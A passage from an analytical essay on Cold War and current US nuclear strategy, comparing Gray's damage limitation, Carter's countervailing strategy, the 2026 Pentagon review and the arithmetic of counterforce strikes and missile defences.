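The 1980 article is often remembered for its casualty figure, though not always accurately. It estimated about 20 million American casualties if the United States combined its offensive strategy with defences at home, and said a president could not credibly threaten a strike if the figure were 100 million. Gray drew a similar distinction a year later, when he wrote that the country could recover from 20 million deaths but not from 120 million. However, Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* that the 1980 article's aim equated to limiting American deaths to 100 million.

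The lower figure rested on Gray's assumptions that layers of interceptors would stop most warheads and that people would have left the cities. He also expected Soviet planners to spend many warheads on military targets. The Air Force was proposing to hide its new MX missiles among 4,600 to 9,000 desert shelters, and warheads aimed at the shelters could not also be used against cities. He admitted that the details had to remain imprecise. He noted that many defence commentators saw no good reason to expect fewer than 100 million immediate deaths, while some studies by Boeing put the losses very low. Gray thought everyone was honest but used different assumptions. Harold Brown, Carter's former defence secretary, was among the pessimists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* quotes him as saying that more than 100 million people could die in the United States alone, with as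 many again in the Soviet Union and in Europe.

Gray allowed for more than 20 million American deaths. In the 1981 report he expected 10 to 20 million in a war that went very well for the United States. A few pages later he wrote of accepting casualties of 10 or 20% of the population. In a country of about 230 million, that means 23 to 46 million people, though it may include the injured.

Gray put "tolerable" and "acceptable" in quotation marks and never said who should judge what counted as either. He wrote that he found no number of deaths acceptable, and that the real choice was between a catastrophe the country could survive and one it could not. To show that societies recover from enormous losses, he cited England's plagues of the 1340s and 1660s and the Thirty Years War in central Europe. These are weak examples. He was claiming losses of about a third of the population, but the plague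 of 1665 killed about a quarter of Londoners and far less than a third of England. Plagues also leave houses, roads and fields intact.

Even if he was right about recovery, it is the wrong test of credibility. We can infer little about whether a president would start a war from whether the society would survive it, because the decision depends on whether the ally is worth the loss. A cut in expected deaths from 120 million to 20 million changes that decision only if saving the ally is worth between 20 million and 120 million American lives to the president. It is hard to think of a president who would have valued West Germany that highly, let alone the Persian Gulf.

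Gray came close to conceding this. He expected many survivors to think the issues at stake had been trivial compared with the deaths, as people came to think about the First World War. He also thought that probably no American administration could argue openly for superiority, because it would have to say how many Americans it expected to die. Soviet leaders might reasonably have wondered whether a president who could not mention 20 million deaths to Congress would accept them in a crisis. Gray listed a similar objection, that an analysis predicting "only" 20 million casualties would not strengthen a president's resolve even if he believed it.

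The other purpose of damage limitation is to save lives if war comes anyway, and the case for this doesn't depend on deciding what losses are tolerable. Defences that cut deaths from 120 million to 20 million would reduce expected deaths unless they made war at least six times as likely. If they cut deaths only to 90 million, making war a third more likely would cancel the benefit. Gray also relied on this argument, which is better than the one about credibility. But it supports damage limitation only as insurance and is no reason to think that allies are any safer.

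### Defeat by Soviet standards

Gray also thought that American planners had threatened the wrong things. Soviet governments had killed close to 20 million of their own people in the 1920s and 1930s, and he doubted that their successors would fear civilian deaths as much as an American government would. He judged that Soviet leaders most feared losing political control at home and over their empire. He therefore argued that American forces should threaten the Soviet armed forces, the political leadership, officials whose appointments the Communist Party controlled, the links between Moscow and the provinces, and important parts of the KGB, the security service.

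He thought it was not enough for Soviet leaders to expect that they would fail to win. The United States might still lose a war that the Soviet Union did not win, and a stalemate between the nuclear forces would not reverse a Soviet advance in Europe. He wanted Soviet leaders to expect the defeat of their armed forces and, in the last resort, of the Soviet state.

Scholars disagreed about what Soviet leaders believed. Robert Arnett, whose study Gray cites, concluded that they did not think nuclear war could be won in any meaningful sense. The British historian Michael Howard described them as cautious and rather fearful men. Gray accepted most of Howard's description. He claimed only that Soviet leaders thought victory possible and prepared for it, not that they were confident of winning. But even leaders who care mainly about power might fear an attack on cities, because party officials,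 police headquarters and ministries are mostly there. Assured destruction therefore already threatened much of what Gray wanted to threaten.

A more serious problem is that such leaders might stop holding back once they believed the threat was being carried out. A government that can still survive if it stops fighting has a reason not to fire at American cities, but its leaders lose that reason if they think that they and their state are finished whatever they do. The threat to end the Soviet state may therefore help to prevent a war, but also make it much harder to keep a war from destroying American cities if one starts anyway.

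Gray recognised much of this. He warned that an early strike on the leadership might rule out a negotiated end to the war, and that the United States could not then blunt the retaliation it should expect. American planners had not decided whether to make such a strike at the start, hoping to paralyse the Soviet command, or to hold it back as a last threat to protect American cities. Gray also doubted that the strike would bring down the Soviet state, since frightened citizens might rally to the government. He called much of the American talk of breaking the Soviet Union into regions "really fanciful".

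His solution was to limit damage physically, without depending on Soviet restraint. Yet in 1981 he had written that the harm to American cities would depend partly on Soviet restraint in choosing targets. If the figure of 20 million depends on some restraint, it does not fit well with a war aimed at destroying the Soviet state. If it does not, the defences must stop nearly everything a desperate government could fire.

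### Five postures compared

Gray's 1981 report sets out five classes of nuclear posture and gives the arguments for and against each. He took some care to describe the postures he rejected in terms their supporters would accept.

| Posture | What it involves | Main objection Gray gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured vulnerability | Survivable forces able to destroy 100 or more Soviet cities, with no attempt to limit damage | Guarantees unlimited catastrophe if deterrence fails |
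| Mutual assured vulnerability with flexibility | The same, plus small strikes meant to shock the Soviet Union into stopping | No good next move if the Soviet Union strikes back |
| Counterforce and counter-control preeminence with recovery denial | Strikes on Soviet forces and political control, with a final threat to the economy needed for recovery | American cities stay exposed, so the president is still deterred |
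| Damage limitation for deterrence and coercion | The same offensive threat, plus layered defence of the American homeland | Deaths might far exceed the estimates, and leaders would be terrified anyway |
| Damage limitation with defence dominant | Defences strong enough to outweigh offensive weapons, preferably on both sides | Perhaps fifty years away, and weakens threats made on behalf of allies |

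Gray described official American policy in 1981 as counterforce and counter-control, at least on paper, and recommended damage limitation for deterrence and coercion. He considered this a modest step because the government had already accepted that it should threaten what Soviet leaders valued, and he wanted it to pay the same attention to protecting Americans. He thought a damage-limitation programme might just be feasible by the late 1980s and certainly would be in the 1990s.

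Gray rejected a world dominated by defences. Donald Brennan, an American strategist, had argued in 1969 that the United States should prefer live Americans to dead Russians. Gray found this morally right and thought it foolish to live under the threat of annihilation indefinitely. But if both superpowers had good defences, he argued, an American strike would be more believable and would do much less harm. If defences cut the punishment in the first invented example from 1,000 to 200, the break-even q rises from 8% to 40%. Gray also expected European allies to conclude that the United States had made itself safe and left them expendable.

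Gray's argument requires the United States to be well protected while the Soviet Union remains exposed. Shelters and interceptors alone cannot guarantee that, which is why he wrote of superiority and not simply of defence. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether the Soviet Union would have let the advantage last. Gray thought that American industry could sustain it, and that those who disagreed should bear the burden of proof.

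### Superiority when some weapons get through

Jervis's basic objection is that superiority does not protect cities if a few enemy weapons survive. This applies to the recommended posture as much as to any other. In reply, Gray accepted that some warheads would arrive, but he saw an enormous difference between losing some cities and losing nearly all of them.

Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, built a more careful argument on that answer in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), whose title reverses that of Jervis's 1984 book. He accepts Schelling and Jervis's view that crises are contests in risk-taking, but adds that the risk each side will run depends both on how much it cares about the issue and on how badly it would suffer in a war. A state with nuclear superiority would suffer less, so it can accept a higher risk for the same stake, and an opponent that knows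 this should back down sooner or not start the crisis. He supports the theory with statistics on past crises.

This repairs the weakest part of Gray's argument, because nobody has to believe that a president would trade 20 million Americans for an ally. The president only has to accept a somewhat higher chance of war. The earlier example shows how much difference this makes. The ally was worth 100 to the attacker and 50 to the defender, and only a risk of general war above 0.8% deterred the attacker.

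| American losses in a general war (invented values) | Most risk accepted for an ally worth 50 | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, with no damage limitation | 0.5% | No |
| About 7,100, if half as many warheads arrive | 0.7% | No |
| About 1,700, if deaths fall from 120 million to 20 million | 3% | Yes |

The middle row assumes that American losses would follow the same curve as the Pentagon's estimates of Soviet deaths, which McNamara used. In those estimates, halving the warheads delivered from 200 to 100 cut deaths by less than a third. Superiority can therefore make a guarantee to an ally believable, but the advantage may have to be far more than moderate, and it is unclear whether any defence could achieve the reduction in the last row.

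The table also treats a loss of 20 million people as one-sixth as bad as a loss of 120 million. Jervis would probably object that a president who expects to lose New York and Washington is already about as frightened as a person can be, so further losses would hardly change what he will risk. Kroenig thinks leaders would care a great deal about those further losses. Both are claims about how people reason under a strain that almost nobody has experienced, and Kroenig's is at least the more natural way to value lives. But if Jervis is even partly right, the risk leaders will accept rises more slowly than the table suggests.

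Using superiority in this way can also make general war more likely. The president in the last row will accept six times the risk of general war that the president in the first row will, for an ally worth the same. At the highest risk each will accept, expected American deaths are 600,000 in both cases (3% of 20 million and 0.5% of 120 million). If the Soviet Union backs down early, the United States keeps both the ally and the protection. If it does not, and the president goes to that limit, the sixfold risk of war cancels the whole benefit of the defences.

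## The countervailing strategy and limited nuclear options

The Carter administration thought that a president needed more choices than threatening Soviet cities, so it adopted the countervailing strategy. The United States would plan for nuclear wars of many sizes and try to ensure that the Soviet Union could not come out ahead in any of them. Gray wanted to make American cities safe in a general war, but the administration did not attempt this.

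### What Carter ordered

When Carter took office in 1977, the main American war plan was the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), a set of huge preplanned strikes. Richard Nixon had asked for smaller options in 1974, but Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, complained that most of what military planners had produced was still "massive in both direct and collateral damage". He also thought that preparing only for an all-out war made one more likely. The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) document the three years of argument that followed.

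The result was *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, which President Carter (1980) signed on 25 July 1980. He wanted any adversary considering aggression to see that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory". If deterrence failed at first, American forces had to fight well enough to deny the adversary its war aims and inflict unacceptable losses, or at least losses greater than its gains. Carter wanted the same forces to help deter non-nuclear attacks on allies.

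The countervailing strategy requires both denial and punishment. In the earlier formula, denying the adversary its war aims lowers p, and making its costs exceed its gains means making qC greater than pV. The second requirement can be much less demanding than assured destruction, because an adversary that hopes to gain a province can be deterred if it expects to lose more than the province is worth.

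Carter's directive called for most of the first American response to a Soviet nuclear attack to hit military and control targets: nuclear forces, command centres, conventional forces and the industry that directly supported them. Planners also had to prepare attacks on the Soviet political control system and on industry in general, and a president could order these at once or withhold them for a long time. The most survivable weapons would be kept in reserve for later in the war. Carter no longer made it a priority to prevent the Soviet economy from recovering, whereas the 1974 guidance had called for moderate damage to about 70% of the Soviet Union's war-supporting economy.

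Newspapers learned of the directive within two weeks, and some early stories wrongly implied that American plans had until then mainly targeted cities. According to the National Security Archive, the SIOP had always given priority to military targets, and it included provisions for sparing cities unless Moscow had already attacked American ones.

The idea of planning during the war itself had changed more. Reconnaissance systems would find a target, commanders would strike it, and the same systems would check the damage, a cycle that officials called "look-shoot-look". Colonel William Odom, the Brzezinski aide who reworked the Pentagon's draft, described Defence Secretary Harold Brown practising this in an exercise by "chasing general purpose forces in East Europe and Korea with strategic weapons". Using long-range nuclear weapons against armies on the move is denial by Snyder's definition.

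Flexibility had practical limits. A 1979 Pentagon memorandum on dividing the war plan into "building blocks" raised the question of how many options a president could be expected to understand. Brown insisted on keeping an option to launch vulnerable missiles on warning of an attack, before the warheads arrived. Odom and a colleague thought this "operationally a very dangerous thing", but Brown kept the option.

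### Denying victory without winning

For Gray, winning meant attaining American objectives as well as frustrating Soviet ones. Carter's directive required the United States only to frustrate Soviet objectives and have a chance to end the war on terms "as favorable as practical". Because a war that ruined both countries would still meet the requirement that the Soviet Union not win, the strategy could do without the interceptors and shelters on which Gray's depended.

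Walter Slocombe, who had worked on nuclear policy in Carter's Pentagon, defended the strategy on these lines in *The Countervailing Strategy*, a 1981 article in *International Security*. He presented it as a development of earlier American policy, meant to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win by their own standards. Brown likewise called it "evolutionary change" in public, but Brzezinski privately told colleagues that it was "fundamentally different" from the policy of 1974 and that the administration should get credit for it. A State Department official warned that there would be "hell to pay" with allies if the government presented it as a doctrine for fighting wars.

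Reagan's directive of October 1981, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, went further. It said that if a nuclear attack occurred, the United States and its allies "must prevail", which is much closer to Gray's position. The change of verb may have mattered little in practice, though, because Odom later wrote that the new directive kept the general thrust of Carter's and that officials did little of consequence to carry it out.

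The case for denying victory depends on whether Soviet leaders thought victory was possible. The targeting review behind the directive, led by former State Department official Leon Sloss, concluded that they had a concept of victory even in nuclear war. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, doubted it, pointing out that a Soviet analyst who read American military writing could easily decide that Americans believed in winning a nuclear war too. The National Security Archive sides with Shulman, citing post-Cold War studies that found the Soviet military had "no working definition of victory" and little confidence that the country would survive.

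If those studies are right, Soviet leaders already believed that p, their chance of winning a nuclear war, was close to zero, and American plans could not lower it much further. That conclusion doesn't extend to a conventional invasion of West Germany, where Soviet leaders might have thought their chances were good. The plan to strike armies on the move addressed that case, and it is the part of the directive where denial makes the most sense.

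The officials who wrote the policy disagreed about what deterred the Soviet Union. At a White House meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, then secretary of state, agreed that it was "the threat to the Soviet population", but Brown disagreed. Brzezinski, the directive's chief sponsor in the White House, thus held a view close to Jervis's of what deterred the Soviet Union, yet still wanted more options. The two positions are compatible if the threat to the population prevents an all-out attack and the options are for anything smaller.

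### Two charges against the strategy

In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, Jervis argued that the countervailing strategy made sense only if the United States could protect its cities, which American planners had accepted they could not do. He objected that the strategy treated the military results of a limited nuclear war as if they would decide it. Even if the United States destroyed more Soviet divisions and missiles in the first week than it lost, the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities, and it could escalate whenever it disliked how the limited war was going. Fear of retaliation would hold it back, and that fear does not depend much on who is ahead in divisions and missiles.

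Gray made nearly the same complaint from the other side, arguing that a president whose cities were exposed would still be deterred. Both men thought the middle position was unstable, and each wanted its supporters to adopt his own position.

The charge is right about any requirement to come out ahead at every level of fighting, but it is less convincing against the limited options themselves. A president who has just learned that one Soviet warhead has destroyed an American airbase must do something, and carrying out the SIOP would be a terrible response. Jervis objected less to planning limited strikes than to the belief that the side with the better plans would prevail.

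Beres argued in 1981 that the countervailing strategy rested on a mistaken view of how Soviet leaders would respond, since they had no reason to treat an American strike on their forces as limited just because Americans called it that. He also argued that preparing to fight a nuclear war made one more likely. He wanted a return to minimum deterrence, a complete ban on nuclear tests and a joint promise by the superpowers not to use nuclear weapons first. Some former officials shared his worry. Herbert Scoville told reporters that less fearsome ways of using nuclear weapons would weaken the inhibitions against using them at all.

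Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end the war once American weapons had hit the Soviet command centres. Carter's directive partly addressed this, because a president could hold back the attacks on political control and leave someone in Moscow able to negotiate. But command centres were among the targets of the first response, so a Soviet leader who wanted to stop might have had no way to tell his rocket forces. Shulman also feared that publicity about leadership targets would make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable and the strategic balance less stable.

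Defenders could fairly reply to Beres that the strategy did not require confidence that a nuclear war would stay limited, since Brown himself thought this unlikely. If the Soviet Union had already used a few nuclear weapons, an all-out American response would make general war certain, so a limited reply with even a 50% chance of ending the fighting would be better. This is a strong argument for having limited options to answer a limited attack, but a much weaker one for using nuclear weapons first to save an ally who is losing a conventional war, because nobody has used them yet.

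### How sure the president would have to be

The earlier numbers show how demanding first use is. An attacker has an 80% chance of seizing an ally worth 50 to the defender, and general war would cost the defender 10,000. Suppose that a limited nuclear strike on the invading army would cut the attacker's chance to 20%. The strike is then worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to the defender. If r is the risk of general war that the strike adds and L is the loss in such a war, striking makes sense only if

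rL < 30

With L at 10,000, r must be below 0.3%, so the president would need to be more than 99.7% sure that the strike would not set off a general war.

| Value of the ally to the defender (invented) | Loss in a general war | Most added risk the defender accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 50 | About 1,700 (deaths cut from 120 million to 20 million) | 1.8% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 500 | About 1,700 | 18% |

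The table favors limited options because it assumes that the attacker does not respond with a limited strike of its own. If the attacker does respond and restores its chance of success to 50%, the benefit in the first row falls from 30 to 15 and the acceptable risk falls to 0.15%. Gray's question about what the president would do after the Soviet Union struck back applies here.

A strike that is very unlikely to escalate may also fail to deter. In this example the ally is worth 100 to the attacker, so after the strike the attacker still expects to gain 20. If r is 0.1%, its expected loss from general war is only 10, and it may go ahead. If the strike also destroys an army worth 30 to the attacker, however, the attack no longer pays even when r is zero. A limited option that is unlikely to escalate therefore has to deter by what it does on the battlefield. A planner can't get the full benefit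 of both Schelling's and Odom's approaches from the same strike. Schelling wanted nuclear strikes to raise the shared risk and thought the destruction of the target incidental, while Odom wanted to destroy the target and thought the risk would stay low.

### Keeping a nuclear war limited

Odom believed that leaders would hold back because they would realise how vulnerable they were and how scarce their nuclear weapons had become. He thought each side would save its weapons for military targets and might take days or weeks to find ones worth hitting. He expected bursts of strikes, with panic and confusion, followed by pauses while each side searched for targets. His account is fairly detailed given that no such war has happened, and it assumes that both governments could still see what was happening, make decisions and give orders after the first burst.

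Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, examined that assumption in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). A full Soviet attack on American missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports would have taken thousands of warheads, and hundreds or thousands of American ones would still have survived. Ball estimated that just 50 to 100 Soviet warheads could destroy the fixed facilities of the national command system or badly impair the links between the president and the forces. He thought more spending on communications would help, but could not make the system much less vulnerable.

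The force could therefore survive an attack even if the government lost the ability to control it. This is a manageable problem for assured destruction, since retaliation needs only one order to get through, or officers with the authority to act without it. In a limited war, a government also has to know what the enemy has hit, choose a measured reply, send it to the right units, hold back all the others and keep talking to the enemy. Soviet strikes could have damaged command systems unintentionally, because some command posts sit beside the forces they control and nuclear explosions at high altitude can damage electronics over a very wide area. This weakens the obvious objection to Ball, that a Soviet Union trying to keep the war small would have had a reason to spare Washington and its communications.

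Spurgeon Keeny and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky took up the larger argument in *MAD versus NUTS*, published in *Foreign Affairs* the same year. Keeny had been deputy director of the US arms control agency. At the White House meeting of April 1979, he had objected that the targeting study shifted the emphasis from cities and industry to military targets, and Brown had replied that the shift was small. NUTS stood for "nuclear utilization target selection", their name for all doctrines that proposed using nuclear weapons against selected targets in a controlled way. They argued that each superpower's population was hostage to the other because nuclear weapons are so destructive and so hard to stop, and that no change of doctrine could alter this.

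Their argument shows that L is enormous. It is weaker evidence about r, and a person could accept all of it and still think that mutual terror would keep a small war small. The argument becomes damaging when combined with Ball's. If L is 10,000 and the people in charge may lose contact with their forces after a few dozen explosions, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that r is below 1%, let alone below 0.3%.

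The nearest thing to a test was Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon war game of 1983 that used actual American plans and involved senior officials. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the American side tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet side to back down, and the Soviet side responded with an enormous attack. In his account, the game ended with half a billion people dead in the first exchanges and at least as many likely to die later from radiation and starvation. The Pentagon has released its report on the game only with heavy deletions, so Bracken's account is hard to check.

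Opponents of limited options still rely on Proud Prophet. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, for example, treats the game as a demonstration that a small weapon does not guarantee a small response. One game can support that modest claim. It is also some evidence about r, because a single game would be very unlikely to end in general war if limited strikes led to it only 0.3% of the time. But people remember Proud Prophet because it ended so badly, and players who know that nobody will die may escalate more readily than real leaders would. To show that r was below 0.3%, the Pentagon would need about 1,000 realistic games in a row without a general war. Supporters of limited first use are the ones who need such evidence, and nobody has anything close to it.

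### The Pentagon review of 2026

The dispute returned in 2026, when the Defense Department began a review of nuclear strategy under Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, previewed it at a conference in Omaha on 5 August. The same day, NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to damage limitation and more to tactical nuclear weapons for use in a regional war with China or Russia. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields than strategic ones.

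The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) gives the fullest record of what Colby said. He wanted "rationally employable, limited options" that had a chance of "favorably managing escalation". He said a large strategic strike could bring a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about", or, more plausibly, the president could refuse to order it. Gray made almost the same argument about self-deterrence 45 years earlier.

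Colby's remedy differs from Gray's. He said that the United States needed a plan that amounted neither to blowing up the world nor to "We take them out, you know, problem solved". He was rejecting both assured destruction, as a threat no president would actually carry out, and the hope of disarming the enemy. He added that since both the United States and China had nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". This is consistent with Jervis's view, but American governments have traditionally refused to acknowledge it about China.

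Allies are central to the case. UNIAN's *В США готовят новую ядерную стратегию на случай войны* reports that a senior Pentagon official told NBC extended deterrence is credible only if leaders have nuclear options that common sense suggests they could use. The official argued that an adversary will not believe leaders who have only extreme measures. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Colby was more worried about a local war in which someone used a few nuclear weapons than about a mass attack on the United States. Correll argued that more varied weapons in a region would make an adversary less willing to use its own there.

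The Pentagon has not abandoned damage limitation. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that the decision to prioritize regional weapons suggests the administration will not, for now, try to stay ahead of both Russia and China. He expected the United States to keep some ability to limit damage from either country, but described the problem of limiting damage from both at once as "being punted for another day".

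In *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for smaller arsenals, welcomed any move away from damage limitation but strongly opposed building more tactical weapons. It blames damage limitation for decades of growth in American and Russian forces and for giving opponents a reason to launch early in a crisis. On tactical weapons, it noted that the United States already has two types, an air-dropped bomb and a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and is acquiring two new cruise missiles that could serve a similar purpose.

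The association also overstated its case by claiming that, without damage limitation, the United States would have no plausible reason to enlarge its arsenal in response to Chinese or Russian growth. A larger Chinese force could destroy more American weapons before they were launched, which is Wohlstetter's concern and is unrelated to protecting American cities. Planners who still wanted to strike armies and command posts in both countries would also have more targets as those countries armed. But the association is right that the requirement to destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons grows more directly with the opponent's arsenal than any other requirement does.

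Objections in Congress have come from both directions. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more at odds with President Trump's promise to strengthen the nuclear deterrent. Many members evidently want a larger strategic force, since Congress had already paid to reopen missile tubes on submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. They are less likely to resist the regional options. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended authorising two new tactical weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*).

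Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, criticised the regional options in a letter of 24 November to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. According to Common Dreams, they called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" and urged him to drop the plans at once. They wrote that if President Trump regards low-yield weapons as more credible to use, deploying them makes nuclear war more likely.

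That is a real drawback of the policy, and Colby's argument depends on the same fact. A weapon can deter better if a president might really use it, but that also means he might use it in a war. Whether the policy raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war depends on how many wars the threat prevents. Neither the senators nor Colby has shown whether it would prevent enough of them to lower the risk.

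The Pentagon has not published the review, and Colby said in August that it would not do so. The senators' letter still asked for a classified briefing on it and for answers to their questions by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*. The public argument therefore rests on two officials' remarks and on what unnamed people told NBC. Colby and Correll also did not make clear whether new tactical weapons would be for responding to a nuclear attack or for using nuclear weapons first in a war. The case for them is far stronger if they are for responding to an attack.

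### Limited options without damage limitation

Gray presented limited options and damage limitation as a package, but a government can adopt either without the other. The condition rL < 30 shows that they make a threat easier to carry out in different ways. Limited options are meant to reduce r, the risk that a strike leads to general war. Damage limitation reduces L, the loss if that war occurs.

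| Position | Limited nuclear options | Damage limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association (2026) | No new ones | No |
| One massive strike on the enemy's nuclear forces | No | Yes |
| Carter's directive (1980) | Yes | A little, through strikes on Soviet nuclear forces |
| Gray | Yes | Yes, with defences at home |
| Colby's review, as NBC reported it | Yes, mainly regional | Less than before |

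Colby's reported position is in some ways more consistent than Carter's. Carter's 1980 directive put Soviet nuclear forces and command centres among the first targets of a war that was supposed to stay limited. Strikes on those targets are the most likely to look like the start of an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. A regional option against an invading fleet or army leaves the opponent's main nuclear force alone, so the opponent remains confident that it can retaliate.

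A government that chooses limited options without damage limitation relies on the other side's fear of general war to keep the fighting small. That fear, which is Jervis's mechanism, restrains both sides equally. If China and the United States had each used a few nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan, and neither could protect its cities, better tactical weapons might decide the fighting at sea, but they would not determine which government was more willing to risk further escalation. Beijing may well care more about Taiwan than Washington does.

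## How much damage counterforce strikes and missile defences can prevent

Kroenig's version of Gray's argument looks convincing if damage limitation can cut American deaths from 120 million to 20 million, but halving the number of warheads that arrive was not enough in the earlier example. Whether any mix of strikes and defences could achieve the larger cut depends partly on arithmetic, and the basic formulas are short and fairly uncontroversial. Most of the disagreement is about their inputs and about whether one weapon's failure makes the next one's more likely.

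### One warhead against one silo

A silo's hardness is the blast pressure needed to destroy it. Scientific American (1983) gave 2,000 pounds per square inch as the general estimate for American Minuteman silos. The lethal radius, L, is the distance within which a given warhead destroys a target of that hardness. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land.

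An appendix to *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), a Pentagon study, gives a formula for the chance that a target survives one shot. Subtracting that from 1 gives the single-shot kill probability, P:

P = 1 − 0.5^(L²/CEP²), with L = kY^(1/3)

Y is the warhead's explosive yield, and k gets smaller as the target gets harder. When L equals the CEP, half the warheads land close enough to destroy the target, so P is 50%. When L is twice the CEP, P is about 94%. An attacker can double the ratio of L to CEP by halving the CEP or by making the warhead eight times as powerful, so better guidance is usually the easier way to destroy silos.

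Some missiles also fail before they reach their targets. Suppose P is 0.95, which requires a lethal radius about 2.1 times the CEP, and 85% of the attacker's missiles work. One shot then destroys a silo about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.85). About 19% of silos survive one shot, and about 3.7% survive two if the shots are independent.

| Invented example | 20 launchers | 400 launchers |
|---|---|---|
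| Average number surviving two shots each | 0.7 | 15 |
| Chance that none survives two shots each | 47% | Less than one in a million |
| Average number surviving three shots each | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Chance that none survives three shots each | 87% | 6% |

The two-shot attack destroys 96% of the launchers in both columns. Against 20 launchers, it gives the attacker almost an even chance of escaping retaliation, but against 400 it gives practically none. It may still save many lives in the second case, because the 15 surviving missiles would do less damage than all 400, so saving some lives is a different goal from escaping retaliation.

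### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The two shots may not be independent. If both warheads ride on the same missile, an engine failure loses both, and the share of silos that survive rises from 3.7% to about 15%. Planners can avoid this by using warheads from different missiles, but a flaw in the fuze or an error in the guidance software could still affect the whole force, and nobody has ever tested hundreds of missiles at once. The explosion of the first warhead may also destroy or deflect the second, a problem called fratricide.

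In a largely historical survey of more than 40 models of US-Soviet exchanges, Leitenberg (2026) points out that the constraints on American counterforce limited Soviet counterforce just as much. More American weapons would therefore have survived a Soviet attack and been available to retaliate.

The formula also assumes the attacker knows where every launcher is and that the missiles are still there when the warheads arrive. Missile trucks can move, submarines can hide, and a government that trusts its warning systems can launch before the attack lands. Each change in the table below starts from a base case of two shots at each of 20 launchers.

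| Change to the 20-launcher example (invented) | Average number of missiles left for retaliation | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.7 | 47% |
| Both warheads come from the same missile | 3.0 | 4% |
| 5% chance that a shared fault ruins the whole attack | 1.7 | 45% |
| Launchers are mobile and the attacker finds each one 80% of the time | 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 25% chance that the victim launches everything on warning | 5.6 | 35% |
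| The victim also has one hidden submarine with 12 missiles | 12.7 | None |

The shared fault barely changes the chance of complete success, but it more than doubles the average number of survivors, because all 20 survive when the fault ruins an attack. Extra warheads don't help with a fault like this, and they do little against mobile launchers, since the main problem is finding them. An estimate based only on the numbers of warheads and silos is therefore close to a best case for the attacker.

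An attacker that finds one missile submarine would still have to locate it precisely enough to destroy it, then keep trailing it while doing the same for every other missile submarine at sea (Arms Control Association, 2018). The association was writing about American submarines, but an attacker facing several Russian ones would have the same difficulty.

### Adding interceptors

Missile defences can stop some of the missiles that survive a first strike. Suppose each missile carries one warhead and the defence has a 70% chance of destroying each warhead. With 400 launchers, about 4.4 warheads would get through on average instead of 15, and the chance that none gets through would be only 1%. With 20 launchers, the chance of escaping retaliation entirely would rise from 47% to 80%. A defence that a full attack would overwhelm can thus be quite useful against the missiles left after a successful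 first strike.

That example assumes the defence can recognise warheads and has enough interceptors. Glenn Kent, an American general and weapons analyst, worked through a case that is harder for the defender in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). An attacker sends 1,000 warheads at 1,000 targets, and the defender has 200 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success. The interceptors destroy 140 warheads and save 14% of the value of the targets. If the attacker replaces 20 warheads with 400 light decoys that the defender can't tell apart from warheads, the share saved falls to 11%. With 800 decoys, it falls to just under 9%.

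The defender does much better if its radars can work out where each warhead is going. Kent assumed that a quarter of the targets contained half the value. A defender facing no decoys would save about 32% by using all 200 interceptors to protect the 200 most valuable targets. With good information, the same interceptors could save more than three times as much as they would against 800 convincing decoys, which is a reason to be cautious about estimates based only on the number of interceptors.

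### The Pentagon's 1964 price for survival

In 1964 Kent led the Pentagon's best-known attempt to estimate the cost of damage limitation, working for Harold Brown, who then ran defence research. Kent's team asked how many Americans would survive a Soviet attack on their cities, depending on how much the Soviet Union spent on the attack and how much the United States spent on limiting the damage. The team finished a first version, *Damage Limiting* (1964), in January, and in September completed the *Summary Study*, which used studies from the armed services and civil defence officials.

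The team divided the American budget so that the last dollar spent on each kind of protection saved the same number of people. It also let the attacker adapt, such as by avoiding defended cities when each missile would kill more people in undefended ones. Fallout shelters were the best value. For $5.2 billion, they would have saved 20 to 30% of the population, or 40 to 60 million people, across a wide range of attacks. Adding $25 billion of missile and bomber defences to the shelters would have raised the share of people surviving a 400-missile attack from about 52% to 77%.

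In the example Kent reproduces, the Soviet Union spends $37 billion on its attacking forces. The United States has to spend $28 billion for 70% of its people to survive:

- $12.8 billion on missile defences
- about $6 billion on missiles to strike Soviet forces
- $5.2 billion on shelters
- about $3 billion on bomber defences
- about $1 billion on hunting submarines

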